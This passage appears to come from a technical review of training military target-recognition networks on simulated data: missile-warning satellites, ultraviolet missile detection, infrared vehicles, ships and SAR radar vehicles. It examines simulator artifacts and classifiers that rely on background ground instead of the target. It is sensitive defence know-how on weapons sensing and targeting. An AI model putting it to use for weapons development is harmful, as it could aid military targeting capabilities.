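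Sinn did not test whether the networks used any of these regularities, for example by changing the source of the backgrounds while keeping the objects the same. Sinn did not test the networks on real data either, but in the last chapter proposes obtaining a real video, generating similar objects in ASSET, training a network on them and comparing it with a traditional tracking algorithm. Sinn fairly described the first phase, a feasibility study, as a "successful first step towards transfer learning to real sensor data".

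### Detecting warning targets in single frames

Stumpp and colleagues criticized the earlier ASSET work for its small frames and limited variety. They simulated 128-by-128-pixel frames from geostationary orbit, with random satellite positions, aim points, target locations and hardware noise. They discarded frames with missing output or a target outside the picture, which left 420,000 of 700,000. From these they selected 161,000 with fairly faint targets as a benchmark.

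To measure difficulty, they divided the target's brightest pixel by the variation in the surrounding background:

peak ratio = max(*S*) / σ

Here *S* is the light that ASSET adds for the target, and σ is the standard deviation of the pixels in the surrounding 35 by 35 block, excluding the central 5 by 5. If σ is 50 and the target's brightest pixel adds 500, the ratio is 10. This ratio falls when the target is over broken cloud, unlike one based only on hardware noise. The benchmark's targets had ratios up to 25, with an average of 10.24.

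Nine of the ten networks trained successfully. Each detected more than 80% of the targets to within a pixel, with fewer than 0.17 false detections per frame. Detection was almost certain above a ratio of 10 and fell quickly towards zero below 5, regardless of the network. The overall detection rate therefore depends heavily on how many faint targets the benchmark contains.

The networks had between 0.37 million and 31 million parameters, but their detection rates were all between 81.6% and 84.3%. These similar rates don't show that the networks all use the same cues, just as equal accuracy didn't show this for D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers. False alarm rates differed more. Switching from one network to another raised detection from 82.3% to 84.3% but increased false alarms from 0.028 to 0.120 per frame, which the team considered unacceptable.

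These networks processed one frame at a time, so they could not use regularities in how targets move. In a single frame, a faint missile differs from a bright speck of cloud mainly in how its light spreads over neighbouring pixels, and in this study that spread came from ASSET's model of the optics. Stumpp and colleagues used the same model to make the labels, counting a pixel as part of the target if it received more than 2.5% of the target's light. Training therefore rewarded the networks for reproducing the simulated blur pixel by pixel. The networks learned part of the real signature if a real telescope blurs light in the same way, and a simulator artifact if it does not. The team had no suitable real images to test which was the case.

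Every frame also contained exactly one target, so the false alarm rate was measured only on scenes with a target, while a warning satellite almost always records scenes without a missile. If engineers divided a satellite image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels into 64 tiles of the size that the team used, 0.028 false detections per tile would add up to about 1.8 per image. Software could remove many of these by requiring a detection to persist over several frames, but a persistent source such as a bad pixel might still pass.

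### Rendered ultraviolet missiles

Possible artifacts are easier to see in a simpler simulation, such as the one in *Passive Missile Detection System for Aerial Platform* (Nasir, 2022). Nasir designed a system to warn aircraft of approaching heat-seeking missiles. It uses ultraviolet light with wavelengths of about 240 to 280 nanometres. Ozone absorbs nearly all sunlight in this range, so a missile's exhaust stands out against a black background. Nasir had no suitable ultraviolet camera and could not fire missiles for training, and the missile videos on public websites were in visible light and filmed from the ground or another third-party view.

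Nasir therefore made almost 1,500 frames in Blender, a 3D animation program, and used 60% for training and 40% for validation. The frames covered five situations, including approaching and departing missiles, a missile chasing another aircraft, and a flight over high-voltage power lines, which also glow at these wavelengths. YOLOv5, a network that draws boxes around objects and labels them, learned to recognize an ordinary plume, a ring-shaped plume and the glow of power lines. Its precision and recall reached 85% to 90%. A separate rule compared the plume's area every ten frames and reported an approaching missile if it had grown.

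The ring represents the exhaust of a missile seen from the front, with the missile's body hiding the centre. A network trained on these frames can learn that an approaching missile looks like a ring. This may be true at close range, but Nasir's own review of the physics notes that air molecules and particles scatter ultraviolet light, which blurs the image of a plume. At longer range, the blur could fill in the ring. The thesis leaves models of combustion and particle scattering to future work, so the shape of the rendered plume may come more from the animation than from the physics.

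The validation scores may also be too high if frames from the same animation went into both the training and validation sets. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the network could have scored well by remembering its training frames. Sinn avoided this in the first phase of the AFIT work by splitting the data by scene instead of by frame.

A later preprint, *YOLOv5-based Passive Missile Detection using simulated Solar Blind Ultraviolet Signatures* (Nasir, Liaquat and colleagues, 2024), again used simulation to make up for limited training data. The team concluded that the method effectively detects simulated missiles and is a promising way to make aircraft safer. Their evidence supports the first conclusion, but supporting the second would require tests with a real ultraviolet camera.

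### Simulated missiles over real backgrounds

Some researchers add simulated targets to real recordings. Altinigneli and Gadaleta (2008), in *Neural network approaches for multi-spectral missile discrimination*, tested networks on simulated missiles overlaid on recorded backgrounds. The method is still in use. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026), a survey, describes a satellite video data set that combines 2,154 background images from public satellite sources with simulated satellite motion and simulated target appearance, brightness and paths.

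When researchers insert simulated missiles into real recordings, a network cannot learn the regularities of simulated clouds or terrain, but the missile is the only simulated thing in the picture. If it is slightly too smooth, or lacks noise that the real sensor adds everywhere else, that difference marks every missile and nothing else. A network could then detect missiles by detecting the editing, much as the pneumonia classifier described by Geirhos and colleagues relied on recognizing hospitals. In a fully simulated scene, the background would have the same smoothness, so it would be a less useful cue. How much this matters depends on how well the researchers blend the missile into the recording.

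### Classifying missiles by their plume or flight

Other researchers assume that a sensor has already detected a launch and try to identify the missile. Eckert (2020), in the Auburn University thesis *On the Classification of Intermediate Range Missiles During Launch*, used simulated flight data with noise calculated from common radar equations. Eckert smoothed the data with a filter that predicts each new position from the previous motion and then partly corrects it. One classifier, a support vector machine, identified every missile in the test set correctly. This score does not show whether the classifier relied on the missiles' physics or on regularities in how the simulator flew them. It also does not show how well the classifier would perform if a real missile had a different thrust or the radar's errors did not follow the standard equations.

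In *Research on infrared point target recognition method*, Ouyang, Shi and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish rocket exhausts of different temperatures when each is only a point of light, a problem closer to satellite warning. They tested their method on simulated images of the view from a high-orbit warning satellite, made with STK, a commercial program for modelling space missions. The test shows that the method can recover a difference that the researchers built into the images. A real exhaust's appearance also varies with altitude, viewing angle and the air between it and the satellite, so the method's usefulness depends on how well the simulation reproduces that variation.

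Studies from 2025 continue to rely on simulated flights. *Advanced Prediction of Hypersonic Missile Trajectories with CNN-LSTM-GRU Architectures* (2025) trains a network to predict a simulated hypersonic missile's path. *Virtual Target Trajectory Prediction for Stochastic Targets* (2025) trains a model to predict where a ballistic target is likely to be at each moment of its flight, and the model reproduces the simulated distribution quite well. All the simulated flights start at exactly the same point, however, which makes the probability density there infinite. The paper is unusual in suggesting that this feature of the simulation could explain one of the model's results. A classifier trained on these flights might treat the starting point as part of the missile's signature and do worse on a launch from somewhere else.

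For some targets, researchers have almost nothing but simulated data. Swami, Bilal and colleagues (2024), in *On-board detection of fast-moving targets using an MWIR sensor*, found no data set for detecting hypersonic glide vehicles, which manoeuvre through the upper atmosphere at up to about 7 kilometres per second, so they created synthetic scenes to test a method that applies a brightness threshold and removes stationary hot spots. These hand-written rules are easier to check for dependence on the simulator than a trained network is. Kildare, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of a Multispectral Image Dataset for ML-Based Space Surveillance*, are making synthetic training images of vehicles re-entering the atmosphere because public satellite images at the relevant infrared wavelengths are scarce.

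*Machine Learning for Launch Assessment* (Dichter, 2021) used altitude and speed data from public webcasts of 122 real rocket launches by three manufacturers, with no simulated flights. The program classifies a new launch by finding the past launches with the most similar flights, allowing for differences in timing. It misidentified the rocket's manufacturer about 12% of the time, and the kind of orbit it was heading for about as often. These results cannot be compared directly with Eckert's perfect score because the categories and data were different. One manufacturer accounted for 100 of the 122 launches, and Dichter attributed many of the errors to flights that had no close match in such a small collection. Dichter proposed adding simulated flights to address this.

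## Experiments that train on simulated scenes and test on real measurements

Researchers who study military vehicles and ships can train a classifier on simulated images and test it on real ones, which the missile researchers could not do. The classifier usually does worse on the real images, and this drop in performance is the simulation-to-real gap. Relying on simulator artifacts is only one possible cause. Most of these experiments measured only the gap, though a few came close to the stricter test of changing an artifact while keeping the signature the same.

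The targets also differ from missiles, since a tank in an infrared or radar image covers many pixels and has a visible shape. Most of the classifiers only identified which vehicle an image showed, so their tests did not measure false alarms on empty scenes.

### Infrared vehicles from three versions of a simulator

*CNN-Based Target Recognition and Identification for Infrared Imaging in Defense Systems* (d'Acremont, Fablet and colleagues, 2019) reports a direct test of whether a more realistic simulator helps. The team, which included an engineer from the missile manufacturer MBDA, trained classifiers to tell military vehicles apart in infrared images, using training images made with the same software at three levels of realism.

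The least realistic data set had 17,280 images of six vehicles. The simulation did not model how heat spreads, so the vehicles had uniform hot spots that real vehicles lack. The middle data set modelled heat flow across each surface and added two trucks, for a total of 23,040 images. The most realistic set used the same scenes as the middle one, but the team recalibrated the vehicles' signatures using real infrared images and temperature measurements. They trained each classifier at least ten times and tested the best run on 40,000 real images from infrared video.

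The team used two scores. Identification counts an answer as right only if the classifier names the exact vehicle. Recognition also accepts another vehicle of the same type, such as a different armoured car. The table shows how much each score on real images rose, apparently in percentage points, when the team trained the same classifier on better simulated data.

| Classifier | Identification, crudest to most realistic | Identification, middle to most realistic | Recognition, crudest to most realistic | Recognition, middle to most realistic |
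|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 8.8 | 5.6 | 16.1 | 5.9 |
| Earlier infrared network (310,000 parameters) | 8.4 | 5.1 | 9.3 | 0.9 |
| Bilinear network (285 million) | 4.5 | 1.1 | 12.6 | −1.4 |
| Inception v3 (23 million) | 9.0 | 8.2 | 25.8 | 15.1 |
| The team's compact network, fully connected version (540,000) | 23.6 | 9.4 | 17.7 | 5.0 |
| The team's compact network (130,000) | 14.7 | 8.5 | 18.0 | 7.4 |

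Every classifier did better with the most realistic data than with the crudest, but the better data sets also have more images and include a truck that appears in the real images and is missing from the crudest data. A classifier trained on the crudest data could not identify this truck because it had never seen it, not because the simulated hot spots were flat. Comparing the middle data set with the most realistic one is a cleaner test because only the vehicles' signatures changed. That change raised identification by 1 to 9 points and recognition by up to 15, although the bilinear network's recognition score fell slightly.

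These figures are approximate because the paper's tables list only changes in accuracy and disagree in places. With the crudest data, the fully connected version started 18 points behind the earlier infrared network in identification. It then gained 15 points more than that network did, so it should have finished about 3 points behind, but a direct comparison in the paper puts it 8 points ahead. The two tables may draw on different training runs.

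The gap between simulation and real measurements shrank as the simulator improved, but the experiment doesn't show that the classifier relied on artifacts. The classifier might have used the flatness of the hot spots as a cue, or the wrong temperatures might instead have hidden real differences between vehicles. The team could have distinguished these explanations by flattening the hot spots in some test images and comparing the classifier's answers. Recalibration also depended on real images of the vehicles, which engineers of a warning system would lack for any missile that has never flown in view of their sensors.

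Performance on real images also varied a lot from one training run to the next. D'Acremont and colleagues trained their compact network ten times with the standard ReLU activation function, which outputs zero for negative inputs. The standard deviation of its identification score on real images was 8.24%. If the scores follow a bell curve, two runs would differ by more than ten points about 40% of the time. After the team switched to leaky ReLU, which lets a small part of each negative input through, the standard deviation fell to 2.82% and the best run improved by 4.75 points.

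The simulated test would not have revealed differences of this size. All the classifiers compared scored about the same on held-out simulated images with the vehicle in the centre, but on real images the compact network beat the earlier infrared network by almost 20 points in identification. D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern with photographs, where models with equal held-out scores behaved differently elsewhere.

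Another test examined reliance on artifacts more directly. The simulator supplied a perfect box around each vehicle, so every training picture had the vehicle exactly in the middle. When the team shifted the box in held-out simulated images, most of the classifiers kept an identification score above 80% only for shifts of up to 10% of the box's size, while the compact network did so for shifts of up to 30%. The vehicle looked the same after a small shift, so the classifiers had probably come to depend on its position. Larger shifts also cut off part of the vehicle, which must account for some of the loss. The team ran this test only in simulation because they did not know the exact centres of the vehicles in the real images.

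### Ships in a real infrared video

Finding ships at sea is closer to missile warning, since the network has to locate the target as well as name it. Westlake, Volonakis and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning for Automatic Target Recognition*, simulated ten classes of ship, from corvettes to a passenger ferry. They gave each ship nine sets of surface temperatures and rendered it from every direction at ten distances and three camera angles, producing 972,000 images. The sea and sky were initially uniform, and during training a program covered them with clouds, waves and coastlines from ordinary photographs.

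The team measured performance with the F-score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

*F* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

On the simulated training images, the network's precision was above 0.98 and its recall above 0.92, for an F-score of about 0.95 or more. On a real infrared video, its best F-score was 0.42. Adding 8,343 photographs of ships from the internet to the training data raised this only to 0.50. Randomly altering the brightness of those photographs to make them look more like infrared images raised it to 0.96. The abstract's figures of 99% precision and 93% recall are for this last version, not for training on simulated images alone.

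A drop from 0.95 to 0.42 is a large simulation-to-real gap, but its cause is unclear. Several regularities in the simulated images could have misled the network. Every image contained a ship, and the program pasted clouds and coastlines around the ship's outline, which might have left a telltale edge. The simulated ships also had no bow waves, and nothing ever stood in front of them. Westlake and colleagues thought that the altered photographs taught the network useful features missing from the simulated images, in which case the gap would not require any misleading regularity. Their data fit either explanation. The test was a single video of one frigate, so both the failure and the recovery could look different with other ships or weather.

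### Varying and editing the simulated images

D'Acremont and colleagues made their simulator more faithful to the real vehicles. Another approach is to make the simulated scenes more varied. In *On the use of simulated data for target recognition and mission planning* (2024), Heslinga, Fokkinga and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO measured what variety contributes, using visible-light images. They rendered 800 images of each of four kinds of military vehicle, against 100 background scenes and with many distances, angles, paint schemes and equipment layouts. Then they reduced one kind of variation at a time, for example by cutting the backgrounds or the viewing directions to four, and retrained the detector.

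Every reduction in the variety of the simulated images lowered the detector's mean average precision on real photographs. This score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a detector finds each object, names it correctly and draws an accurate box around it. With 15 kinds of vehicle, a detector trained only on the fully varied simulated images scored 0.34. Adding two real photographs of each vehicle to the training data raised the score to 0.56, and adding 24 raised it to 0.76. The less varied images gave worse results even with the real photographs mixed in.

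This is evidence that variety helps, but it doesn't show that the detector relied on simulator artifacts. A detector trained on only four backgrounds might use them as cues, or it might have trained on too few to handle unfamiliar ones. Heslinga and colleagues also mapped how their best-trained detector represented images internally and found that real and simulated images formed clearly separate groups, yet the detector still did well on real photographs. A network can therefore represent simulated and real images differently without basing its answers on that difference.

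When missile studies insert simulated targets into real recordings, a network could learn to detect the insertion. The TNO team's sonar experiment is relevant to this risk. The team simulated the echoes of two dummy unexploded munitions, put them into real sonar data and trained a network to tell them from real clutter. If the network had learned to recognize the simulation, it would have mistaken real munitions for clutter. With ordinary sonar images, it did almost as well on real munitions as on simulated ones, so it cannot have relied much on traces of the simulation. It did much worse on the real munitions when the team gave it the same kind of echoes as echo strength by frequency and angle.

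The real test set had only 87 images of munitions, and the team did not establish why the second form failed. The frequency data may have contained stronger traces of the simulation, or the simulated resonances may have been wrong. Either way, how engineers prepare a sensor's data can affect the simulation-to-real gap even when the simulated targets stay the same.

Making simulated images more realistic does not always improve detection. *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (Mital, Malzard and colleagues, 2024) edited simulated infrared vehicles based on a detector's errors. When trained on 9,000 real images showing eight kinds of vehicle from the front and back, the detector reached a mean average precision of 90.0% on real images of their sides. Adding 9,000 simulated images, including side views, to the training set raised this to 94.6%.

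To find the cause of the remaining errors, the team used SHAP, which repeatedly masks random parts of an image to estimate how much each part contributed to the detector's answer. The detector often misidentified a sport utility vehicle (SUV) as a BTR-70, a Soviet-designed armoured personnel carrier. It was responding to the SUV's hot bonnet, which in some views sat where the BTR-70's exhaust would be. When it identified the SUV correctly, it responded more to the vehicle's rear. The simulated SUV had bright reflections that the real one lacked, so the team made its surface duller. Misidentifications of the SUV as a BTR-70 then fell from 57 to 24, and the overall score rose to 95.7%.

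The other edit made the simulation less realistic. The detector also confused the BTR-70 with the ZSU-23, an anti-aircraft vehicle with a hot engine panel at the back. To make the detector give the panel less weight, Mital and colleagues darkened it in the simulated images, although it is bright in real ones. This also raised the score to 95.7%, and both edits together raised it to 96.1%.

The training data included real images, so this was not a pure simulation-to-real test, and gains of about one point are small. The SUV edit is still informative about artifacts. When the team removed one rendering regularity, the false reflections, and retrained the detector, its errors changed as they had predicted. This falls short of the strict test for artifact reliance, which would change the reflections in images shown to an already trained detector.

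### Radar images paired with simulations

Radar researchers have studied simulated training data more systematically. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes received by a moving aircraft or satellite into an image, and it works at night and through cloud. The standard public collection of real SAR images is MSTAR, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA released in the late 1990s. It contains images of tanks, trucks and other military vehicles from many angles.

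In 2019 the Air Force laboratory released SAMPLE, which pairs real images, many of them from MSTAR, with simulated images of the same vehicles at the same angles. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* describes how its makers matched the two. They used photographs and notes from the original measurements to adjust the doors, hatches and equipment on each computer model to match the real vehicle. The radar's wavelength was about 3 centimetres, so even a small hatch in the wrong position could change the echo.

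The simulated ground is consistently flat, evenly rough and empty, while the real ground has slopes, rocks, plants and several kinds of soil. In *Soft Segmented Randomization*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2024) compared the two and found that the ground in simulated images had a different average brightness from the ground in real images and less speckle, the grainy variation typical of radar images.

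The ground in simulated images could indicate which vehicle is shown, even when every vehicle has the same kind of ground behind it. Many teams rescale each image by its brightest point, which makes the ground look darker behind a vehicle with a very strong echo. A network could learn to identify vehicles from this difference, and real ground with a different brightness would then mislead it. Even ground that carries no information about the vehicle can alter a network's answers if the network was trained on only one kind of ground.

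Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) produced the best-known results with SAMPLE. They trained networks only on its simulated images and tested them on its real images of ten kinds of vehicle, where guessing would score about 10%. A standard 18-layer network scored 64%. They then added random noise to the training images, randomly switched off parts of the network during training (dropout) and made the training labels less certain (label smoothing). Together these changes raised the score to 91%, and averaging the outputs of several networks raised it to almost 95%. A classifier trained without real images can therefore do very well on them, at least when the simulation matches them this closely.

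Kim and colleagues tackled the ground directly. They described the brightness of each simulated image's pixels as a mixture of three bell curves. The two darker curves covered mostly ground and shadow, and the brightest covered mostly the vehicle. They randomly changed the average of the two darker curves by up to 60% and their spread by up to 40%, and left the brightest alone. They also added random noise to the whole image. The 18-layer network's accuracy on SAMPLE's real images rose as follows:

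| Training on SAMPLE's simulated images | Accuracy on its real images |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 52.5% |
| With strong random noise only | 61.8% |
| With random changes in brightness only | 90.2% |
| With both | 94.7% |

Seven other networks also improved. SHAP maps showed that parts of the ground strongly influenced the untreated network's answers and that the vehicle influenced them too little. After the treatment, the influential parts were mostly on the vehicle and its shadow.

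This is the strongest evidence of artifact reliance among the studies that tested on real images. The maps show that the untreated network used the ground, and changing the simulated ground during training removed most of the errors. The evidence is incomplete because the random changes also affected the dimmer parts of the vehicle, and because SHAP identifies the influential pixels but not what information the network uses from them. Kim and colleagues could have filled this gap when they pasted real vehicles onto other real ground, but they changed the training images at the same time, so the untreated scores of 52% and 80% in the two experiments do not isolate the effect of the ground. They also seem to have chosen the strength of the changes by comparing accuracy on the real images, which engineers without real images cannot do.

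In a side experiment, they used a program to cut the image sharply into vehicle and ground, so that they could change the ground without touching the vehicle. This did worse than their softer method, with scores below 78% for the 18-layer network. They blamed the sharp boundary, which does not occur in real images. Combining simulated and real material can create a new artifact even when the aim is to remove one.

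### Vehicle models that do not match the test

*Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux, 2022) argues that SAMPLE makes the problem look too easy. SAMPLE's simulated images show the same individual vehicles as the real test images, with the same equipment in the same positions. Its makers also shifted each real image until the vehicle lined up with its simulated counterpart. That requires knowing which vehicle the image shows, which is what the classifier has to determine. SAMPLE also covers only a 70-degree range of viewing directions.

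Camus and colleagues tested the objection in two ways. First, they undid the alignment in SAMPLE's real images and added real images of other variants of two of the vehicles. Second, they made their own simulated images with MOCEM, a radar simulator that their company, Scalian DS, develops for the French defence ministry. They took the vehicle models from the internet and deliberately left the errors uncorrected. For example, the simulated bulldozer's blade was raised while the real one's was lowered, and the simulated ZIL-131 truck was 40 centimetres too long. They tested the networks trained on these images on real MSTAR images taken from every direction.

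| Training method (18-layer network) | SAMPLE as published | SAMPLE, unaligned with added variants | MOCEM, tested on MSTAR | MOCEM with random shifts in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.8% | 33.6% | 23.5% | 43.1% |
| Adversarial training | 76.8% | 39.7% | 27.2% | 54.5% |
| Noise, dropout and label smoothing | 91.1% | 47.9% | 20.3% | 31.4% |

Adversarial training slightly alters each training image in the way that most confuses the network, so that the network learns to withstand small changes. It did best of the methods tested with the MOCEM images, while the method that had done best on the original SAMPLE test did worse than standard training. The ranking of methods can therefore reverse when the simulated images match the real ones less closely.

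All the MOCEM training runs looked healthy, and Camus and colleagues remarked that nothing during training could have revealed the poor results.

The last two columns of the table also suggest reliance on an artifact. The vehicle was always centred in the original MOCEM images. Shifting it randomly by up to five pixels in training left its signature unchanged but raised the standard network's accuracy on real images by almost 20 points. The networks had probably learned to rely on exact positions in the image, much as the infrared classifiers seem to have done. Many errors remained after the shifts, and the wrong vehicle models are an obvious possible cause.

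The brightness of the simulated ground mattered almost as much. With random shifts but no other changes, the standard network scored 43.1% when the simulated ground was about as bright as the real ground, and 25.5% when it was 5 decibels darker, or about a third as bright. The vehicles and the network were the same. Darker ground makes a vehicle stand out more, so this setting also changed the signal-to-noise ratio, and the drop may not come only from the network's reliance on the ground.

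The usual remedy is to randomize the parts of the simulation that engineers cannot know, so that the network trains on many versions of them. Camus and colleagues varied the radar's resolution, the ground, the sensor noise and the vehicle's position, and blanked out some of its brightest points. Compared with random shifts alone, this raised the standard network's accuracy by 7 percentage points when they had guessed the ground's brightness well and by 25 when they had guessed badly. Combined with adversarial training, a larger network and some averaging, it raised accuracy to 75%.

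Part of the remaining gap may have little to do with simulation. Camus and colleagues also trained a network on real MSTAR images of one variant of the T-72 tank and tested it on that variant and others. It averaged 93% on the variant it had seen and 72% on the rest. For the BMP-2, an infantry fighting vehicle, the figures were 80% and 68%. Their network trained only on simulated MOCEM images scored 77% on the T-72 and 80% on the BMP-2. This comparison favours the simulation, because they used their improved method for the simulated images and an older one for the real images. The results still show that a classifier trained on real images can lose accuracy on an unfamiliar version of a vehicle. MSTAR's training and test images also share the same ground, which a classifier can learn to recognize, so the 95% that networks reach after training on real images is a doubtful benchmark.

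### Two simulators compared

Later work with MOCEM shows how much of the gap comes from the simulator. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delhommé and colleagues (2025) varied the individual reflecting points on the simulated vehicles and reached almost 71% on real MSTAR images. Camus, Houssay and colleagues kept their vehicle models, surface materials and training method the same and changed only the simulator.

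The simulator MOCEM finds standard reflecting shapes on a vehicle, such as flat plates and corners, and calculates each one's echo from a formula. Salsa, a newer program from the same company, traces rays as they bounce around the vehicle and adds up the ones that return. Networks trained on MOCEM images reached 80.6% accuracy on real images, compared with 86.4% for networks trained on Salsa images. Training on both raised accuracy to 87.9%, perhaps because the two programs simplify different things.

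The gap of almost six points between the simulators shows that the way they render the same vehicles affects the results. Salsa may reproduce the real signatures more faithfully, or MOCEM may add regularities that mislead a network. A test on real images cannot distinguish these explanations.

Camus and colleagues credited about 4 points of MOCEM's improvement since 2022 to a change in how they handled reflecting points that fall between pixels, which their earlier images had not represented properly. That flaw is similar to the one in the hypothetical missile simulator, which centres every blur exactly on a pixel, and it suggests that such a small detail can noticeably reduce performance. The evidence is indirect, since they retrained the networks after the correction.

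Accuracy averaged 87.9% but also varied by vehicle. The networks recognized the bulldozer 99% of the time but the T-72 tank only 76% of the time, and they misclassified about a fifth of the T-72 images as the similar T-62. If either tank counts as a correct answer for the other, overall accuracy is 92%.

MSTAR has been public for decades, and a team that keeps testing against it may unintentionally tune its simulator to that data. Camus and colleagues therefore ran a blind trial on real measurements of different targets from a different radar. The people who made the simulated images and trained the networks never saw the test data. The paper reports similar results but gives no figures. A blind trial like this would be a good way to test a launch classifier on the available real launches.

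### Realism, variety and the simulated ground

Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, studied radar waves that bounce between a vehicle and the ground before returning to the radar. They used Salsa to simulate ten sets of 21,600 images, changing only the ground under the vehicles from set to set. They then trained networks on each set and tested them on real MSTAR images.

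Networks trained on images without these bounces scored 77.9%, and those trained on images with perfectly flat ground scored 79.4%. Training with nine kinds of rough ground, from tarmac to extremely uneven terrain, gave scores between 82.3% and 86.4%. Making the ground rough therefore raised the score more than adding the bounces did, because flat ground returns them too strongly and too regularly.

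The team then tested how much the networks depended on the ground they had trained on. They simulated the same vehicles at new angles on each of the nine kinds of ground and added small disturbances to imitate the difference between simulated and real images. Networks trained on a single kind of ground averaged 93.0% on new images with the same kind of ground and 3.7 points less on images with another kind. This test fits the definition of artifact reliance as closely as any of these experiments, although the measured effect is modest and the test images were simulated. The bounces are a genuine part of a vehicle's radar signature, so the artifact here is the lack of variation in the ground.

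Networks trained on a random mixture of all nine grounds averaged 93.6% in the same test and did about equally well on each ground. On real images they scored 86.5%, and averaging five of them gave 87%. The best single ground had scored almost the same, 86.4%, but the team could identify it only by testing on real images, whereas using the mixture did not require knowing which ground was best.

Tracing more rays did not always improve accuracy. Salsa took about seven hours to generate the images with one ray per square millimetre of surface, and about seven minutes with one per square centimetre. The faster setting gave the best accuracy, 85%, although the differences between these settings were slight. Accuracy fell sharply, to 42%, only when the rays were very sparse, at one per 1,000 square centimetres.

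Realism and variety are therefore less opposed than they may seem. Realism helped when it corrected something the classifier depended on, such as the temperature of a vehicle or the roughness of the ground, and extra precision elsewhere added little. Variety did best where the engineers did not know the right value, as will often happen when they simulate a missile attack. However, they can only vary a value within a range they have thought of. The radar results cannot show how a classifier would do outside that range because, as far as the Salsa team knows, all the MSTAR vehicles stood in the same field.

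## Radar classifiers that recognized the background instead of the vehicle

Most of the radar experiments that tested on real images took at least some of them from MSTAR. Peng, Xie and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* that MSTAR images often show every vehicle of one type on the same ground. A network can therefore identify many of the vehicles by the ground around them. This is the best-documented military example of a classifier using the wrong cue, although it involves no simulator.

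The standard test does not reveal when a classifier is recognizing the background, because the training and test images show the same individual vehicles on similar ground. The radar looks down at an angle of 17 degrees in the training images and 15 degrees in the test images.

It is unclear why the ground differs between vehicles, which the Salsa team believed all stood in one field. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) notes that the height, density and water content of plants change the radar echo even on flat grassland, so a network might be able to tell patches of one field apart. According to *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026), the collection details that might explain the difference are not public.

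The ground in MSTAR images resembles a scenario convention in a simulator, because someone chose where each vehicle would stand and that choice affects the background in both the training and test images. A missile simulator would have a similar cue if its scripts always launched one type of missile from the same silo field, because a classifier could then identify the missile by the terrain.

MSTAR is only partly comparable to simulated missile data. Its radar measured real ground, so the case provides no evidence about rendering regularities or idealized noise. A simulator's cue could also be more reliable than MSTAR's, because a script can repeat a convention exactly while real ground varies from image to image. However, engineers can read and change their own scripts, while MSTAR's users have to infer from the images what the collectors did.

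### Recognition with the vehicle removed

According to Shaya, Schumacher and colleagues showed in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods reached high scores by using the ground that MSTAR's training and test images share, and they warned against assuming those scores would hold in real conditions. MSTAR remained the usual benchmark. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduces a newer data set, estimates that more than half of the studies in the field still rely on MSTAR.

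In *SAR ATR of Ground Vehicles Based on LM-BN-CNN*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2018) objected that earlier networks did not account for this overlap. They also trained a network on the ground alone. Peng and colleagues report that it identified the missing vehicle more than 40% of the time, over four times the rate expected from chance.

Shaya repeated the experiment with a modern network. Shaya set the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128 by 128 image to zero, which left a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these frames identified the vehicle 73.3% of the time. Accuracy was 74.9% when only the central 64 by 64 pixels were removed, so the useful information is not confined to the ground right beside the vehicle. A small network trained from scratch still scored 39.9% when the frame was only 8 pixels wide.

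The vehicles in MSTAR can clearly be identified from the ground around them, but these networks had nothing else to learn from. A network trained on whole images may use the ground less. Shaya's network scored 98.5% when given only the central square of each image and 99.1% when given the whole image, so the vehicle's immediate area is enough for a nearly perfect score. To find out which cue a network uses, researchers have to alter the images they test it on after training.

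### Hiding regions from a trained network

In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* (2020), Belloni, Aouf and colleagues tested a network trained on whole MSTAR images. They divided each test image into the vehicle, its radar shadow and the remaining ground, then blacked out each region and each combination of regions.

| Regions left visible | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All three | 98% |
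| Vehicle and ground | 65% |
| Vehicle and shadow | 33% |
| Shadow and ground | 27% |
| Vehicle only | 34% |
| Ground only | 23% |
| Shadow only | 16% |

On average, hiding the ground hurt recognition almost as much as hiding the vehicle, but the effect varied widely between vehicles. The network recognized the BTR-70 personnel carrier 70% of the time from the ground alone and 6% of the time from the vehicle alone. For the ZSU-23, the figures were 4% and 99%.

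The 23% accuracy on ground alone comes almost entirely from three vehicles: the BTR-70, the BRDM-2 scout car and the ZIL-131 truck. The other seven average about 3%, which is worse than guessing. The truck scored 97%, but Belloni and colleagues suspected that the network might label images "ZIL" when it was uncertain. If so, the truck's score doesn't show that the network recognized the ground under it.

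Blacking out a region also creates an image unlike any in the training set, which may itself cause some of the errors. A shadow is already dark, so hiding it changes the image less than hiding the ground does, which may partly explain why it reduced accuracy less. Belloni and colleagues also note that some of the information in the ground is legitimate, because echoes that bounce between the vehicle and the ground can appear outside the vehicle's outline.

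In another test, they slid a small black square over the images and recorded how often the network still gave the right answer at each position. For the BRDM-2 and the BTR-70, covering part of the surroundings reduced accuracy more than covering part of the vehicle. A second network, trained without randomly shifted images, seemed to depend on the surroundings for the 2S1 and the ZIL-131 as well.

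### Dividing a decision among three regions

Li and colleagues wanted a single number for how much the ground contributes to a network's answer. They used the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here the players are the vehicle, the shadow and the ground, and the winnings are the network's score for the correct vehicle. The value of region *i* is

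φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

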